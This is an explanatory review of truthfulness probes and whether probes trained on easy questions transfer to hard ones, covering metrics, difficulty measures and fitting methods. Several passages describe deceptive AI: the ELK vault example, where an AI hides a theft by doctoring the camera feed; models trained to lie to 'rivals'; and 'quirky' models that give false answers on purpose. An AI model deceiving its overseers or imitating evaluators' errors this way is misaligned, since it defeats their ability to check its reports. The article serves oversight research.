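# Truthfulness probes trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones

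## Why a truth detector would be trained on easy questions

A truthfulness probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal state and estimates whether a sentence the model has read, or an answer it has written, is true. Researchers build these probes because a model can write something false even when its internal state distinguishes the true version from the false one. The probe has to learn this distinction from labelled examples, and people can label only what they can check, so the examples are mostly easy. But the probe would be most useful on questions that nobody available can answer. Researchers use the term easy-to-hard transfer for training a probe only on easy questions and then testing it on hard ones.

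Using a probe requires access to a model's internals, which outside researchers have only if the developer publishes the weights. Most of the evidence therefore comes from open models with 0.4 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which are far weaker than the leading systems of late 2026.

### From a sentence to a score

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. "The city of Paris is in France." becomes about eight tokens, the last of which is the full stop. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector using the tokens before it. The vector for one token after one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly studies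 Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector. In this model, the eight-token sentence produces 256 hidden states, or about a million numbers, and a probe usually reads only one of those states.

Poulis and colleagues read the hidden state above the final full stop, since only the last position can draw on the whole sentence. An experiment in *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) supports this choice. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt ending with the claim that Chicago is in Canada and a request to call the claim true or false. They then ran the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, copied hidden states one at a time from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, and recorded how far each copy pushed the model from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Copies had a large effect in three places: over the city name, over the last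 word and full stop of the claim, and where the model's verdict was already forming. Marks and Tegmark interpreted the hidden states over the last word and full stop as representing whether the claim is true.

The probe itself is one line of arithmetic. Take the hidden state *h* at the full stop, subtract the average hidden state of the training sentences *μ*, multiply each of the 4,096 numbers that remain by its own weight, and add up the products:

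*s* = *w* · (*h* − *μ*)

A squashing function, σ(*s*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)), turns the score into a number between 0 and 1 that can be read as a probability. If the Paris sentence scores 2, its probability of being true is 0.88, and if "The city of Paris is in Australia." scores −1, its probability is 0.27. The list of weights *w* is a direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and the score measures how far the activation lies along it, so *w* is called the truth direction. Training a probe means choosing *w* from labelled sentences without changing the language model. There are several methods for doing this, and some transfer better than others.

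A linear probe can detect a distinction only if the model already represents it along a direction in its activations. A successful probe is therefore evidence that the model represents the distinction, but weaker evidence that the model uses it when it writes.

### Counting pairs

The usual measure of a probe is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the fraction of pairs of one true and one false sentence in which the true sentence gets the higher score. Suppose a probe gives three true sentences the scores 2.0, 1.1 and 0.3, and three false ones 0.6, −0.4 and −1.0. The true sentence scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 0.3 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. An AUROC near 0 means that the probe ranks the sentences almost perfectly in the wrong order, so its scores still carry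 information about which sentences are true.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 10 to all six would leave it at 0.89, but a rule that calls every positive score "true" would then accept the false sentences as well. This can happen with real models. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested whether Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, could tell if a conclusion followed from its premises. The model answered yes on all 1,200 trials, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A linear probe on its hidden states ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.964. The margin between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" had an AUROC of 0.887, and moving the threshold on that margin raised the model's accuracy to 81%. A probe can fail in the same way on harder questions if its scores keep their order but all drift to one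 side of the cut-off. A high AUROC on hard questions is therefore evidence that the probe's direction still separates true from false, but using the probe as a yes-or-no alarm also requires finding the right cut-off without labels for hard questions.

AUROC also depends on the layer. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applied probes fitted on plain sentences to sentences in chat format. In Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC was 0.92 at layer 56, but the probes did no better than chance in layers 24 to 30.

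### True statements and correct answers

"Truth" refers to two different labels in this literature. The first is statement truth, where a researcher writes a sentence, the model reads it, and the label depends only on the world. "Paris is in France" is labeled true whichever model reads it. Marks and Tegmark study only this kind of truth and explicitly distinguish it from answering questions correctly. The second is answer correctness, where the model writes its own answer to a question and the label records whether that answer is right. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) defines a data set of this kind as questions, one particular model's answers, and a label for whether the model made up each answer, so the labels change when the model does.

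The difference matters to a probe because it changes what else correlates with the label. A researcher who writes the statements can pair every true one with a false one about the same city. Nobody controls a model's own mistakes this way. They are concentrated on questions that are hard for the model, and the text of wrong answers may also differ from that of right ones. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) reports a strong signal of answer correctness right after the question, before the model has written anything. The signal fades, then peaks at the answer tokens. No answer exists yet when the early signal appears, so it may reflect how likely the model is to get this kind of question right.

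Villuri and colleagues found that hidden-state probes clearly beat simple text features in one setting but not in the other. When the model judged a conclusion that someone else had supplied, the probe scored 0.964, compared with 0.759 for word overlap alone. When the model wrote its own answers, ten features of the visible text did as well as the probes or better. A probe trained on statements can be applied to questions, but it works less well there. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested this with Llama-3.1-8B. Poulis and colleagues summarise the result as strong transfer to logical variations on the training statements and weaker transfer to MMLU and TriviaQA, two standard sets of exam and trivia questions. A good result on statement truth is therefore a reason to test the probe on answer correctness, but it can't replace that test.

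The first successful probes included one trained without labels and one trained with them. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) found a direction in the models' hidden states without labels by requiring the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to one. Averaged over five models, this method was 71.2% accurate, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) used labels to train a small non-linear network on the hidden states of OPT-6.7b and LLaMA2-7b, and reached 71% to 83% accuracy on topics absent from training.

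### Where the labels run out

Neither of those tests tried the probe on questions that people couldn't check, which is where an overseer would want to use it. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the example of a system that learns to judge whether code is correct from a human engineer's labels. The engineer labels ordinary snippets reliably. The system is then given code with planted faults too subtle for the engineer to find, and its verdict would be useful in these cases. Burns and colleagues add that larger models are unlikely to solve this problem. If training rewards text that looks true to the raters, the cause is the reward, and a more capable model can earn it with errors that the raters miss.

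If people label the hard questions too, some labels will be wrong. Human mistakes follow patterns that a classifier can learn, so the probe that best fits those labels will reproduce the mistakes. The main argument for training only on easy questions is that their labels are correct, though the training data then doesn't cover the hard ones. However, correct labels on easy questions don't determine what the probe has learned.

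### Two reporters that agree on everything easy

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center, put this problem in the form that most later work uses. In its example, an AI system runs the defences of a vault that holds a diamond. The system contains a predictor, which takes a camera feed and a planned series of actions and forecasts what the camera will show next. Some plans are too complicated for a person to follow, and some of those might end with the diamond gone and the camera doctored to show it still in place. To forecast the doctored picture correctly, the predictor must somehow have represented the doctoring. This is latent knowledge, meaning information inside the model that its normal output, here a video, leaves out.

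To extract the information inside the predictor, the developers attach a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in plain language. They train the reporter on scenes that people understand completely, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope it will also answer honestly about scenes that people don't completely understand.

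Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation of the room into human terms. If the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video, and reports what a person would conclude from them. The table gives each reporter's answer to the question "Is the diamond still in the room?"

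| Scene | In fact | A person would say | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and tampers clumsily with the camera | No | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and doctors the feed undetectably | No | Yes | No | Yes |

People can label the first three scenes, and the two reporters answer those identically. Their training error is therefore the same, and the data favours neither. They answer the fourth scene differently, but nobody can label it correctly for the training set. A single wrong label would make training favour the simulator, because the simulator copies human errors. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which reports on a later contest for solutions, describes the same problem with two worlds whose camera images match, although the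 diamond is safe in one and gone in the other. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both.

More labels do not obviously help. Christiano and colleagues consider letting one person run the vault, plan the tampering and supply the labels, since that person knows things an observer would miss. But a simulator that reasons more thoroughly than any observer, while still using only human concepts, would match those labels too. They also consider using AI assistants to help people understand more, but the vault's AI might still exploit a fact that people don't understand even with that help. Each step lets people label more questions, but some remain too hard for them.

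This argument sets a deliberately severe standard, under which a training method fails if there is any plausible world in which it goes wrong. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that a reporter would become honest, because the predictor has already done the work that the translator needs. Friedl and colleagues later proved theorems for both halves of the worry. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, then every system capable enough to do its best on the training objective in all circumstances ends up imitating the evaluator. If the evaluator is right throughout training and would err only elsewhere, a method that does not favor any one of several equally capable systems may produce the imitator. Training on easy questions thus makes the failure possible rather than certain, but the theorem does not establish how likely it is.

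### The same ambiguity in a probe

A linear probe is about the simplest reporter one could build, which helps because it cannot simulate a human observer and can only read something the model already represents along one direction. Fitting methods are also more likely to find some directions than others, so the theorem's condition of indifference does not strictly hold. But training on human writing rewards a model for predicting what people would say, including their misconceptions, so the model may well have a direction for "people would call this true" alongside one for "this is true". The two directions would give nearly the same labels on easy questions.

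Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game in which this kind of ambiguity is complete and measurable. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the bit and tell a rival the opposite. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it answered falsely on every rival trial in the test, then fitted a probe for the true bit on ally trials only. On ally trials, the true bit always matches the answer the game calls for, so a probe could fit the labels by reading either one. On rival trials, where the two are always opposite, the probe's AUROC averaged 0.006 for the true bit over three training runs, which is equivalent to 0.994 for the expected answer. A probe fitted on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000, so the hidden states still contained the true bit.

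Ambiguous labels do not always have this result. In two other reward-trained models, versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B that had learned to give every rival the same answer, the ally-only probe kept the right order on rival trials, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. The labels were ambiguous in the same way for all of these models, but the probes learned to track different things. The game is very different from real oversight, because the prompt states the bit outright and the probe may only be reading a stored copy. The repair also needed correct labels from the rival trials, which an overseer of a deceptive model would lack.

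Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) argue in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* that a probe useful for oversight has to overcome two separate obstacles, hard questions and untruthful answers. They also point out that nobody can test a probe directly on questions that human experts can't answer, because there are no known answers to score it against. Researchers therefore take questions whose answers they know, sort them by some measure of difficulty, train the probe on the easier ones, and use the labels for the hard ones only to score it. This can show that a probe generalizes from easier to harder questions that people can answer, but applying the result to questions they cannot answer is still an extrapolation.

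## How studies define easy, hard and success

Studies of easy-to-hard transfer use questions with known answers, so they need a substitute for the difficulty that an overseer would face. They use human judgements of each question, countable properties such as the size of the numbers in a sum, or the errors of weaker models. Which questions count as hard often depends on the measure. Researchers usually report a probe's success on the hard questions as a fraction of some gap in performance, and this fraction becomes unreliable when the gap is small.

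### Three sources of difficulty labels

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase et al., 2024) compares seven measures of difficulty on four sets of questions. Three of the measures are human judgements: the school grade at which people can normally answer the question, an expert's rating from 1 to 3, and the mental skill involved, on a five-step scale from remembering a fact to evaluating. School grade comes closest to what an overseer means by "hard", since it reflects how much education a person needs to check the answer.

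Another three measures are the number of words in the question, characters in the answer, and steps in a worked solution. Mallen and colleagues mostly used countable properties to define difficulty in their twelve sets of true-or-false questions. They treated facts about small cities and little-read books as hard because earlier research had found that models are more likely to know facts about subjects whose Wikipedia pages get more views. In every set, they called the easiest 25% of examples easy and the hardest 25% hard.

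| Questions | Measure | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | School grade | 3 to 5 | 8 |
| MMLU (five science and maths subjects) | Level of education | High school | College |
| StrategyQA (general knowledge) | Facts to combine | 1 to 2 | 4 to 5 |
| GSM8k (maths word problems) | Steps in the solution | 2 to 3 | 6 to 11 |
| Capitals and hemispheres of cities | City population | Largest 25% | Smallest 25% |
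| Authors of books | Ratings on Goodreads, a book review site | Most-rated 25% | Least-rated 25% |
| Addition, subtraction, multiplication | Smaller of the two numbers | Smallest 25% | Largest 25% |
| Science exam, product reviews, sentence logic | Average loss of weaker models | Lowest 25% | Highest 25% |

The last row of the table uses a model-based measure. A model's loss on a question is high when it gives the correct answer a low probability. Mallen and colleagues averaged the loss of models from the open Pythia family, ranging from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Hase and colleagues' seventh measure is similar. They trained four models of about 7 billion parameters on growing amounts of data, from 5 examples to 900, and averaged the probability that each gave to the correct answer. They then tested Llama-2-70b, a much larger model, on the questions that the smaller ones found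 hard. The smaller models stand in for people who can't label the questions that they want a stronger system to answer.

A question that is hard for a model is not necessarily hard for a person. A small language model may fail to multiply four-digit numbers or locate a small town, but a person can check the answers with a calculator or an atlas. Mallen and colleagues warn against using their models' scores to judge how hard the examples are for people. The most relevant questions for oversight are those that the model can answer but people cannot check. If the model doesn't know the answer either, its hidden states may contain nothing for a probe to find.

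Some difficulty measures also reveal the answer. One of the twelve sets asks whether a city has more than 30,000 inhabitants, with difficulty measured by population. The easy quarter consists of the largest cities, so every correct answer is "yes", and a probe can't learn a distinction from examples that all have the same label. Mallen and colleagues therefore left this set out of their easy-to-hard results. Hase and colleagues similarly dropped answer length as a difficulty measure for StrategyQA, where every answer is yes or no and the longer answer is always "yes".

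### How far the measures agree

Hase and colleagues found low correlations between their measures of difficulty. For example, longer questions were not reliably the ones that experts rated as difficult. Yet Llama-2-70b was less accurate on harder questions by every measure except answer length on MMLU. They concluded that each measure captures a different aspect of difficulty and that a study of transfer should use several. Mallen and colleagues found that most of their measures modestly predicted how well their models did, but city population did not.

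Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, tested the human measures against the records of thousands of models. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of exam questions and the ability of the students together. In its simplest form, the probability that model *j* answers question *i* correctly is

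*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θⱼ* − *βᵢ*)))

where *θ* is the model's ability and *β* is the question's difficulty. A model with ability 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. Kordi and colleagues fitted these numbers to results from a public leaderboard, with more than 4,000 models for each of six benchmarks. Models from the newer Qwen3 family, which had no part in the estimates, also did worse as the estimated difficulty rose.

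The human measures mostly did not match these estimates. The number of reasoning steps had a rank correlation of 0.49 with estimated difficulty on GSM8k but −0.08 on MATH, a set of competition problems. For answer length, the correlation was 0.56 on MATH and −0.28 on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Toborek, Müller and Bauckhage (2026), in *Four Quadrants of Difficulty*, found a similar mismatch on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Sentence length, rare words and other features of the text together explained less than 10% of the variation in how hard the questions were for three small models (BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2) to learn. Questions that human annotators disagreed on did tend to be harder for the models. This gives some support to measures based on people's judgments of the task itself, but annotators may disagree because a question is ambiguous rather than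 hard.

The choice of difficulty measure can change the conclusion about transfer. Kordi and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on easy questions often failed to improve on hard ones, whereas Hase and colleagues found that easy training data worked nearly as well as hard data. Kordi and colleagues suggest two ways that measurement could explain the difference. Human measures may put questions that are easy for models into the hard group, which makes transfer look better than it is. Splitting questions into two or three groups also leaves a smaller difficulty gap between training and test questions than their own split into ten. Their experiments used fine-tuning, so they don't show that probe transfer has the same weakness. Poulis and colleagues avoid sorting questions by difficulty. They change the task instead, for example by asking the model to count items in a list, but this gives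 a few separate tasks rather than a range of difficulty.

### The share of a training gap

Hase and colleagues measure success by the supervision gap recovered (SGR). They score a model on hard test questions after training on easy questions, after training on hard questions, and with no labelled examples at all. "Training" here includes fitting a probe, fine-tuning, and putting worked examples in the prompt. Then

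SGR = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

Suppose a model gets 48% of the hard questions right without examples, 56% after easy training and 57% after hard training. The SGR is 8/9, so easy training achieved 89% of the gain from hard training. An SGR of 1 means that easy labels were as useful as hard ones, and 0 means that they were no better than no labels.

The SGR is sensitive to small changes in score. In the example, it would drop from 0.89 to 0.78 if the score after easy training were one point lower. The college-level part of the MMLU set has only 603 questions, so one point is about six questions. For Llama-2-70b with worked examples in its prompt, Hase and colleagues report an SGR of 0.97 ± 0.59 on these questions. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.38 to 1.56, so easy examples may have given well under half the benefit of hard ones, or more benefit than hard ones.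 Hase and colleagues describe the results as statistically significant in the main text, but their appendix gives a *p*-value of 0.079 for the test of whether this SGR is above zero, which misses the usual 0.05 threshold. The StrategyQA estimate, 0.72 ± 0.93, is even less precise. The ARC estimate, based on 1,588 hard questions sorted by school grade, is much more precise at 0.96 ± 0.10.

A model can also have a high SGR and low accuracy. On GSM8k, easy examples recovered most of the available gain (an SGR of 0.79), but Llama-2-70b still solved only 23.7% to 28.2% of the hard problems, whether the examples in its prompt were easy, medium or hard. For an overseer who needs reliable verdicts, accuracy matters more than the SGR.

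A weaker unsupervised baseline also raises the SGR, even when the trained models are the same. Suppose a model scores 24% after easy training and 28% after hard training. With a baseline of 5%, the SGR is 19/23, or 0.83. With a baseline of 15%, it is 9/13, or 0.69. The GSM8k baseline was very low. Llama-2-70b solved 4.8% of problems across all difficulty levels without worked examples, and 56.2% with eight. Some other research trains a strong model on a weaker model's labels and uses the weaker model's score as the baseline. Hase and colleagues object that a strong model may beat a weak one by a wide margin without training, and the ratio would then include that margin as a gain from training.

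### The share of a truthfulness gap

Mallen and colleagues needed a different ratio, because their models answer some questions falsely on purpose. They fine-tuned each model to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name is "Bob". The performance gap recovered (PGR) places a probe's AUROC between two reference probes:

PGR = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

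The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained with correct labels on the model's last layer in Alice's prompts. The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers from the last layer in Bob's prompts. A probe with a PGR of 1 separates true from false as well as a probe trained on a truthful model, and a probe with a PGR of 0 does no better than one that reproduces Bob's answers, including his mistakes.

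In the hardest test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. Averaged over the data sets, the floor AUROC was 0.53, the ceiling 0.87 and the best probe 0.79. The best probe therefore recovered 0.26/0.34, or about 0.76, of the gap between floor and ceiling. Mallen and colleagues report 0.75, calculated before rounding. Rounding each AUROC to two decimals can alone move the result anywhere between about 0.74 and 0.79.

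The ratio is much less stable for single data sets. On the data set about whether a city is the capital of its region, the floor was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93, because fine-tuning had largely failed to teach the models Bob's mistakes. Dividing by this gap of 0.04 multiplies every difference by 25, and one unsupervised probe received a PGR of −8.43. On the book authors data set, the floor and ceiling both rounded to 0.64, and PGR values ranged from −23.80 to 5.38.

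Solving the formula for AUROC gives the value used to compute each reported PGR, up to rounding. The table lists these values for the simplest supervised probe in the study, a logistic regression on the last token of the prompt.

| Data set | Floor | Ceiling | Reported PGR | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 0.89 | 0.93 | −0.93 | 0.85 |
| Product reviews | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
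| Modular addition | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Squaring | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

The probe for capitals ranks true statements above false ones 85% of the time but has a negative PGR. The probe for squaring is only slightly better than guessing but has a PGR of 0.59, so comparing the two by PGR alone would favor the worse probe. The floor for squaring is far below 0.5 because Bob calls particular wrong results true, so a probe that matches Bob's labels ranks many false statements above true ones. Random guessing, with an AUROC of 0.5, would get a PGR of 0.43 on this data set.

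To reduce this instability, Mallen and colleagues average the AUROCs over data sets before taking the ratio. For their best method, this gives the reported PGR of 0.75, whereas the plain mean of the eleven PGR values for single data sets is 0.27. Their order is better, because the 0.27 is mostly due to the tiny gaps for capitals and authors. But the 0.75 still combines data sets on which probes did well with others on which they barely worked, so the AUROC for each data set is more informative.

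### Known answers and questions that age

Both ratios require correct labels for hard questions to score the probe. SGR also requires them to train the comparison model, and PGR requires them to measure the ceiling. Mallen and colleagues relate their design to "sandwiching", in which experts know the answers but the method being tested may learn only from people who know less. Researchers score the method against the experts' labels, and the restriction simulates an overseer who does not know the answers.

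Expert labels can also be wrong. Hase and colleagues cite estimates that human experts get 89.8% of MMLU right and at most 72% of the hard questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They warn that their findings may not extend to questions such as unsolved scientific problems, where almost no amount of human effort produces a reliable label. They also couldn't rule out that the test questions were in the models' training data. If they were, a model could answer a hard question from memory, which would look like transfer.

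Hard questions also become easy as models improve. Llama-2-70b answered 48.3% of the MMLU science and maths questions correctly without examples and 56.8% with ten. On all of MMLU, *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) records a rise from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 91.8% for o1 in late 2024, above the estimate for human experts. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fits a curve to the best scores over time, and the curve levels off at 94%. The makers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer report an MMLU score, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). The paper adds that a developer may have other reasons for leaving out a score. Even on MMLU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview reached 90.1%, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

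This doesn't invalidate the older experiments. College questions were hard for Llama-2-70b, and they are still hard for a person without the relevant degree to label. A stronger model would make a more realistic test in one respect, since it would know many answers that an ordinary labeller can't check. But if it answered 92% of the hard questions correctly before any training, it could gain at most eight points, and a difference of one or two points between easy and hard training would change SGR a lot. Newer exams leave more room for improvement, but only for a while. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* reports that leading models gained 30 percentage points in a single year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI.

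## How a probe is fitted to easy questions

To fit a probe, a researcher writes a prompt template, picks a token and a layer to read, runs the model on labelled easy questions and stores one hidden state per question. An algorithm turns the stored states and labels into a list of weights. The researcher then decides which end of the probe's scale means "true" and where to put the cut-off.

### The template and the token

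Mallen and colleagues compared three kinds of template on Mistral 7B. Their main experiments used the same wording for every question in a data set. In a second version, each question got one of ten or more templates that differed in style and syntax. A third version kept the varied wording but ended every prompt by asking whether the statement was factually correct. The average PGR across all probes was 0.63 with a single template, 0.41 with mixed templates and 0.61 with the closing question. With mixed templates, PGR fell most for the unsupervised probes, in one case from 0.67 to −0.01. Logistic regression did slightly better with mixed templates.

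The closing question may help because it makes the model evaluate whether the statement is true. Burns and colleagues point out that a probe can succeed only if the model can evaluate the truth of the input and does so while reading it. A model reading a false sentence in the middle of a story may not need to check it.

Probes usually read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, but small differences in position matter. When Marks and Tegmark read the last word of a statement instead of the full stop, the largest differences between hidden states sometimes reflected the word itself. For example, statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false. Reading the full stop avoids this, but models don't always summarise the sentence there. LLaMA-2-70B did so for statements about cities but not for those about Spanish vocabulary.

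Some methods use contrast pairs. The researcher appends each possible answer to the question in turn, for example "Yes" and then "No", and reads the hidden state at the answer. This requires two candidate answers. Mallen and colleagues advise caution about their contrast-pair results because these hidden states come from a position that their fine-tuning did not cover.

### The layer

Mallen and colleagues found that early layers carry little signal of any kind and that middle layers tend to transfer better than late ones. They therefore choose the *earliest informative layer*. They fit a probe on every layer, measure each probe's AUROC on held-out questions of the same kind as the training questions, and take the first layer *l* for which

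AUROC(*l*) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (AUROC(best) − 0.5)

Suppose the best layer has an AUROC of 0.90, which is 0.40 above chance. A layer needs 95% of that margin, or 0.38, so the rule picks the first layer that reaches 0.88, even if the best one comes ten layers later. If no layer qualifies, which can happen only when even the best one ranks the questions worse than chance, Mallen and colleagues use the middle layer. The rule requires labels only for easy questions, so an overseer could apply it. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, instead picked the layer where one of their probes did best on GSM8K, and then tested several methods on that same dataset. An overseer without correct labels for the hard questions couldn't choose a layer this way.

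Late layers are risky to probe because the model chooses its next token directly from the last hidden state, so what it is about to write is prominent in these layers. If the model answers all the easy questions truthfully, a probe on a late layer can fit this output instead of the truth, and it will then label the model's false answers as true.

Burns and colleagues tested probes on UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. They put wrongly answered questions in front of each prompt, which lowered the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of a probe on the decoder fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, while that of a probe on the encoder rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. They add that the prefix may have confused the model because it was unusual, since correctly answered questions had a similar effect.

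The late layers still encode the truth, however. Mallen and colleagues used correct labels to train a probe on last-layer hidden states from the prompts in which their models give Bob's false answers. Its AUROC was 0.862, compared with 0.867 in the truthful prompts. But when a model answers easy questions truthfully, its output matches the truth, so the fitting method has no basis for choosing the truth over the output.

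Marks and Tegmark found that in LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements separate in later layers when the statements are logically more complicated, such as two claims joined by "and". A layer that is just informative enough for simple statements may therefore be too early for complicated ones.

### Fitting with labels

The training set is now a list of hidden states, each with a label. Let *x* be a hidden state minus the training set's average, and let *y* be its label, 1 for a true item and 0 for a false one. Mallen and colleagues trained on up to 4,000 items per data set.

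**Logistic regression** searches for the weights *w* and the constant *b* that give the correct labels the highest probability. It minimises

*L* = −(1/*n*) Σ [ *y* log σ(*w* · *x* + *b*) + (1 − *y*) log(1 − σ(*w* · *x* + *b*)) ] + λ‖*w*‖²

A true item with a predicted probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes affect the fit most. The last term penalises large weights, which is necessary because a probe with 4,096 weights and 4,000 training items can usually separate those items perfectly in many ways. The formula suits the data if the log-odds of truth change linearly along some direction. It does not distinguish truth from other features that help to predict the labels.

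**Difference-in-means** requires no search. The weights are the average hidden state of the true items minus that of the false ones:

*w* = *μ*⁺ − *μ*⁻

This gives the truth direction if the true and false items differ on average only in truth. If true items more often contain a famous name, *w* also includes the direction for famous names, in proportion to that imbalance.

**Linear discriminant analysis** (LDA) corrects this difference for the way the hidden states spread out:

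*w* = Σ⁻¹(*μ*⁺ − *μ*⁻)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much, and in which directions, items vary around the average of their own class. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the weights in directions where items of the same class differ a lot and increases them where they differ little. LDA suits data in which true and false items spread out in the same way. Marks and Tegmark prove that if both classes are also normally distributed, logistic regression finds the same direction as LDA, given unlimited data.

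Marks and Tegmark use a hypothetical case to explain why they prefer difference-in-means. Suppose a model stores truth along the direction (1, 0) and another feature along (1, 1), and the two vary independently. Difference-in-means gives the truth direction, (1, 0), but the resulting score also picks up some of the other feature. Logistic regression gives roughly (1, −1), which cancels the other feature and so classifies better, but is not the direction along which the model stores truth. Marks and Tegmark therefore apply the covariance correction only when the test and training items come from the same data set, and use plain difference-in-means otherwise.

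The correction could also make the probe less accurate on hard questions. If some direction hardly varies among the easy items, LDA can give it a very large weight. If the hard items vary much more in that direction, that direction will dominate their scores.

**Logistic regression on contrast pairs** uses both completions of each question. Let *x*⁺ be the hidden state after "Yes" and *x*⁻ the one after "No", each with the average of its own group subtracted. The probe has two sets of weights:

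*P*("Yes" is correct) = σ(*w*₁ · *x*⁺ + *w*₂ · *x*⁻ + *b*)

If *w*₂ = −*w*₁, anything the two hidden states share cancels, such as the topic or length of the question. Logistic regression can learn other weights, so this cancellation isn't guaranteed. Canavan and colleagues enforce it by scoring every question with *w* · (*x*⁺ − *x*⁻). Even then, differences between the answers themselves remain, such as one sounding more familiar than the other.

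### Fitting without labels

Two other methods fit a truthfulness probe without labels, so a researcher could in principle use them on the hard questions themselves. Both start from contrast pairs, in which the most obvious difference between the two hidden states is that one follows "Yes" and the other "No". Burns and colleagues removed this difference by subtracting the average of the "Yes" group and the "No" group from their respective hidden states. Mallen and colleagues instead used LEACE, which erases all linear information about which answer the prompt ends with.

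**Contrast-consistent search** (CCS) is the name of Burns and colleagues' label-free method. A linear probe gives each completion a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No". The method minimises the average over all questions of

(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The left-hand term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the right-hand term rewards confidence by pushing the smaller probability towards zero. With *p*⁺ = 0.9 and *p*⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. With 0.5 for both, it is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. Training can get stuck in a poor solution, so Burns and colleagues run it ten times and keep the probe with the lowest loss. Their final probability for "Yes" is the average of *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻.

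CCS finds truth only if truth is the feature that best fits these two conditions. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that other features fit them equally well. If a probe outputs *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 for questions that mention a city, and the reverse for all others, every pair is perfectly consistent and confident. The loss is then zero, although the probe contains no information about the answers. The same is true of any other yes-or-no property of the question. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe on a real model can compute these outputs, but linear probes in the paper's experiments did pick up features other than knowledge. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), subtracting the group averages removes the most prominent difference, which is "Yes" against "No", and CCS depends on knowledge being the next most prominent.

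**Contrastive representation clustering** (CRC) relies on prominence openly. For each question, the researcher takes the difference *x*⁺ − *x*⁻ and then finds the direction in which these differences vary most, known as the top principal component:

*w* = the vector of length 1 that maximises Σ (*w* · (*x*⁺ − *x*⁻))²

If the two completions differ mainly in which one is true, this direction separates the questions whose answer is "Yes" from those whose answer is "No". Burns and colleagues tested CRC on RoBERTa, DeBERTa, GPT-J, T5 and UnifiedQA. It was 70.1% accurate on average, about one point less than CCS, while logistic regression with labels reached 83.7%. CCS and CRC performed similarly, which suggests that truth was often prominent in these data sets. The gap between these two methods and logistic regression measures how much the labels added when the training and test questions were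 of the same kind.

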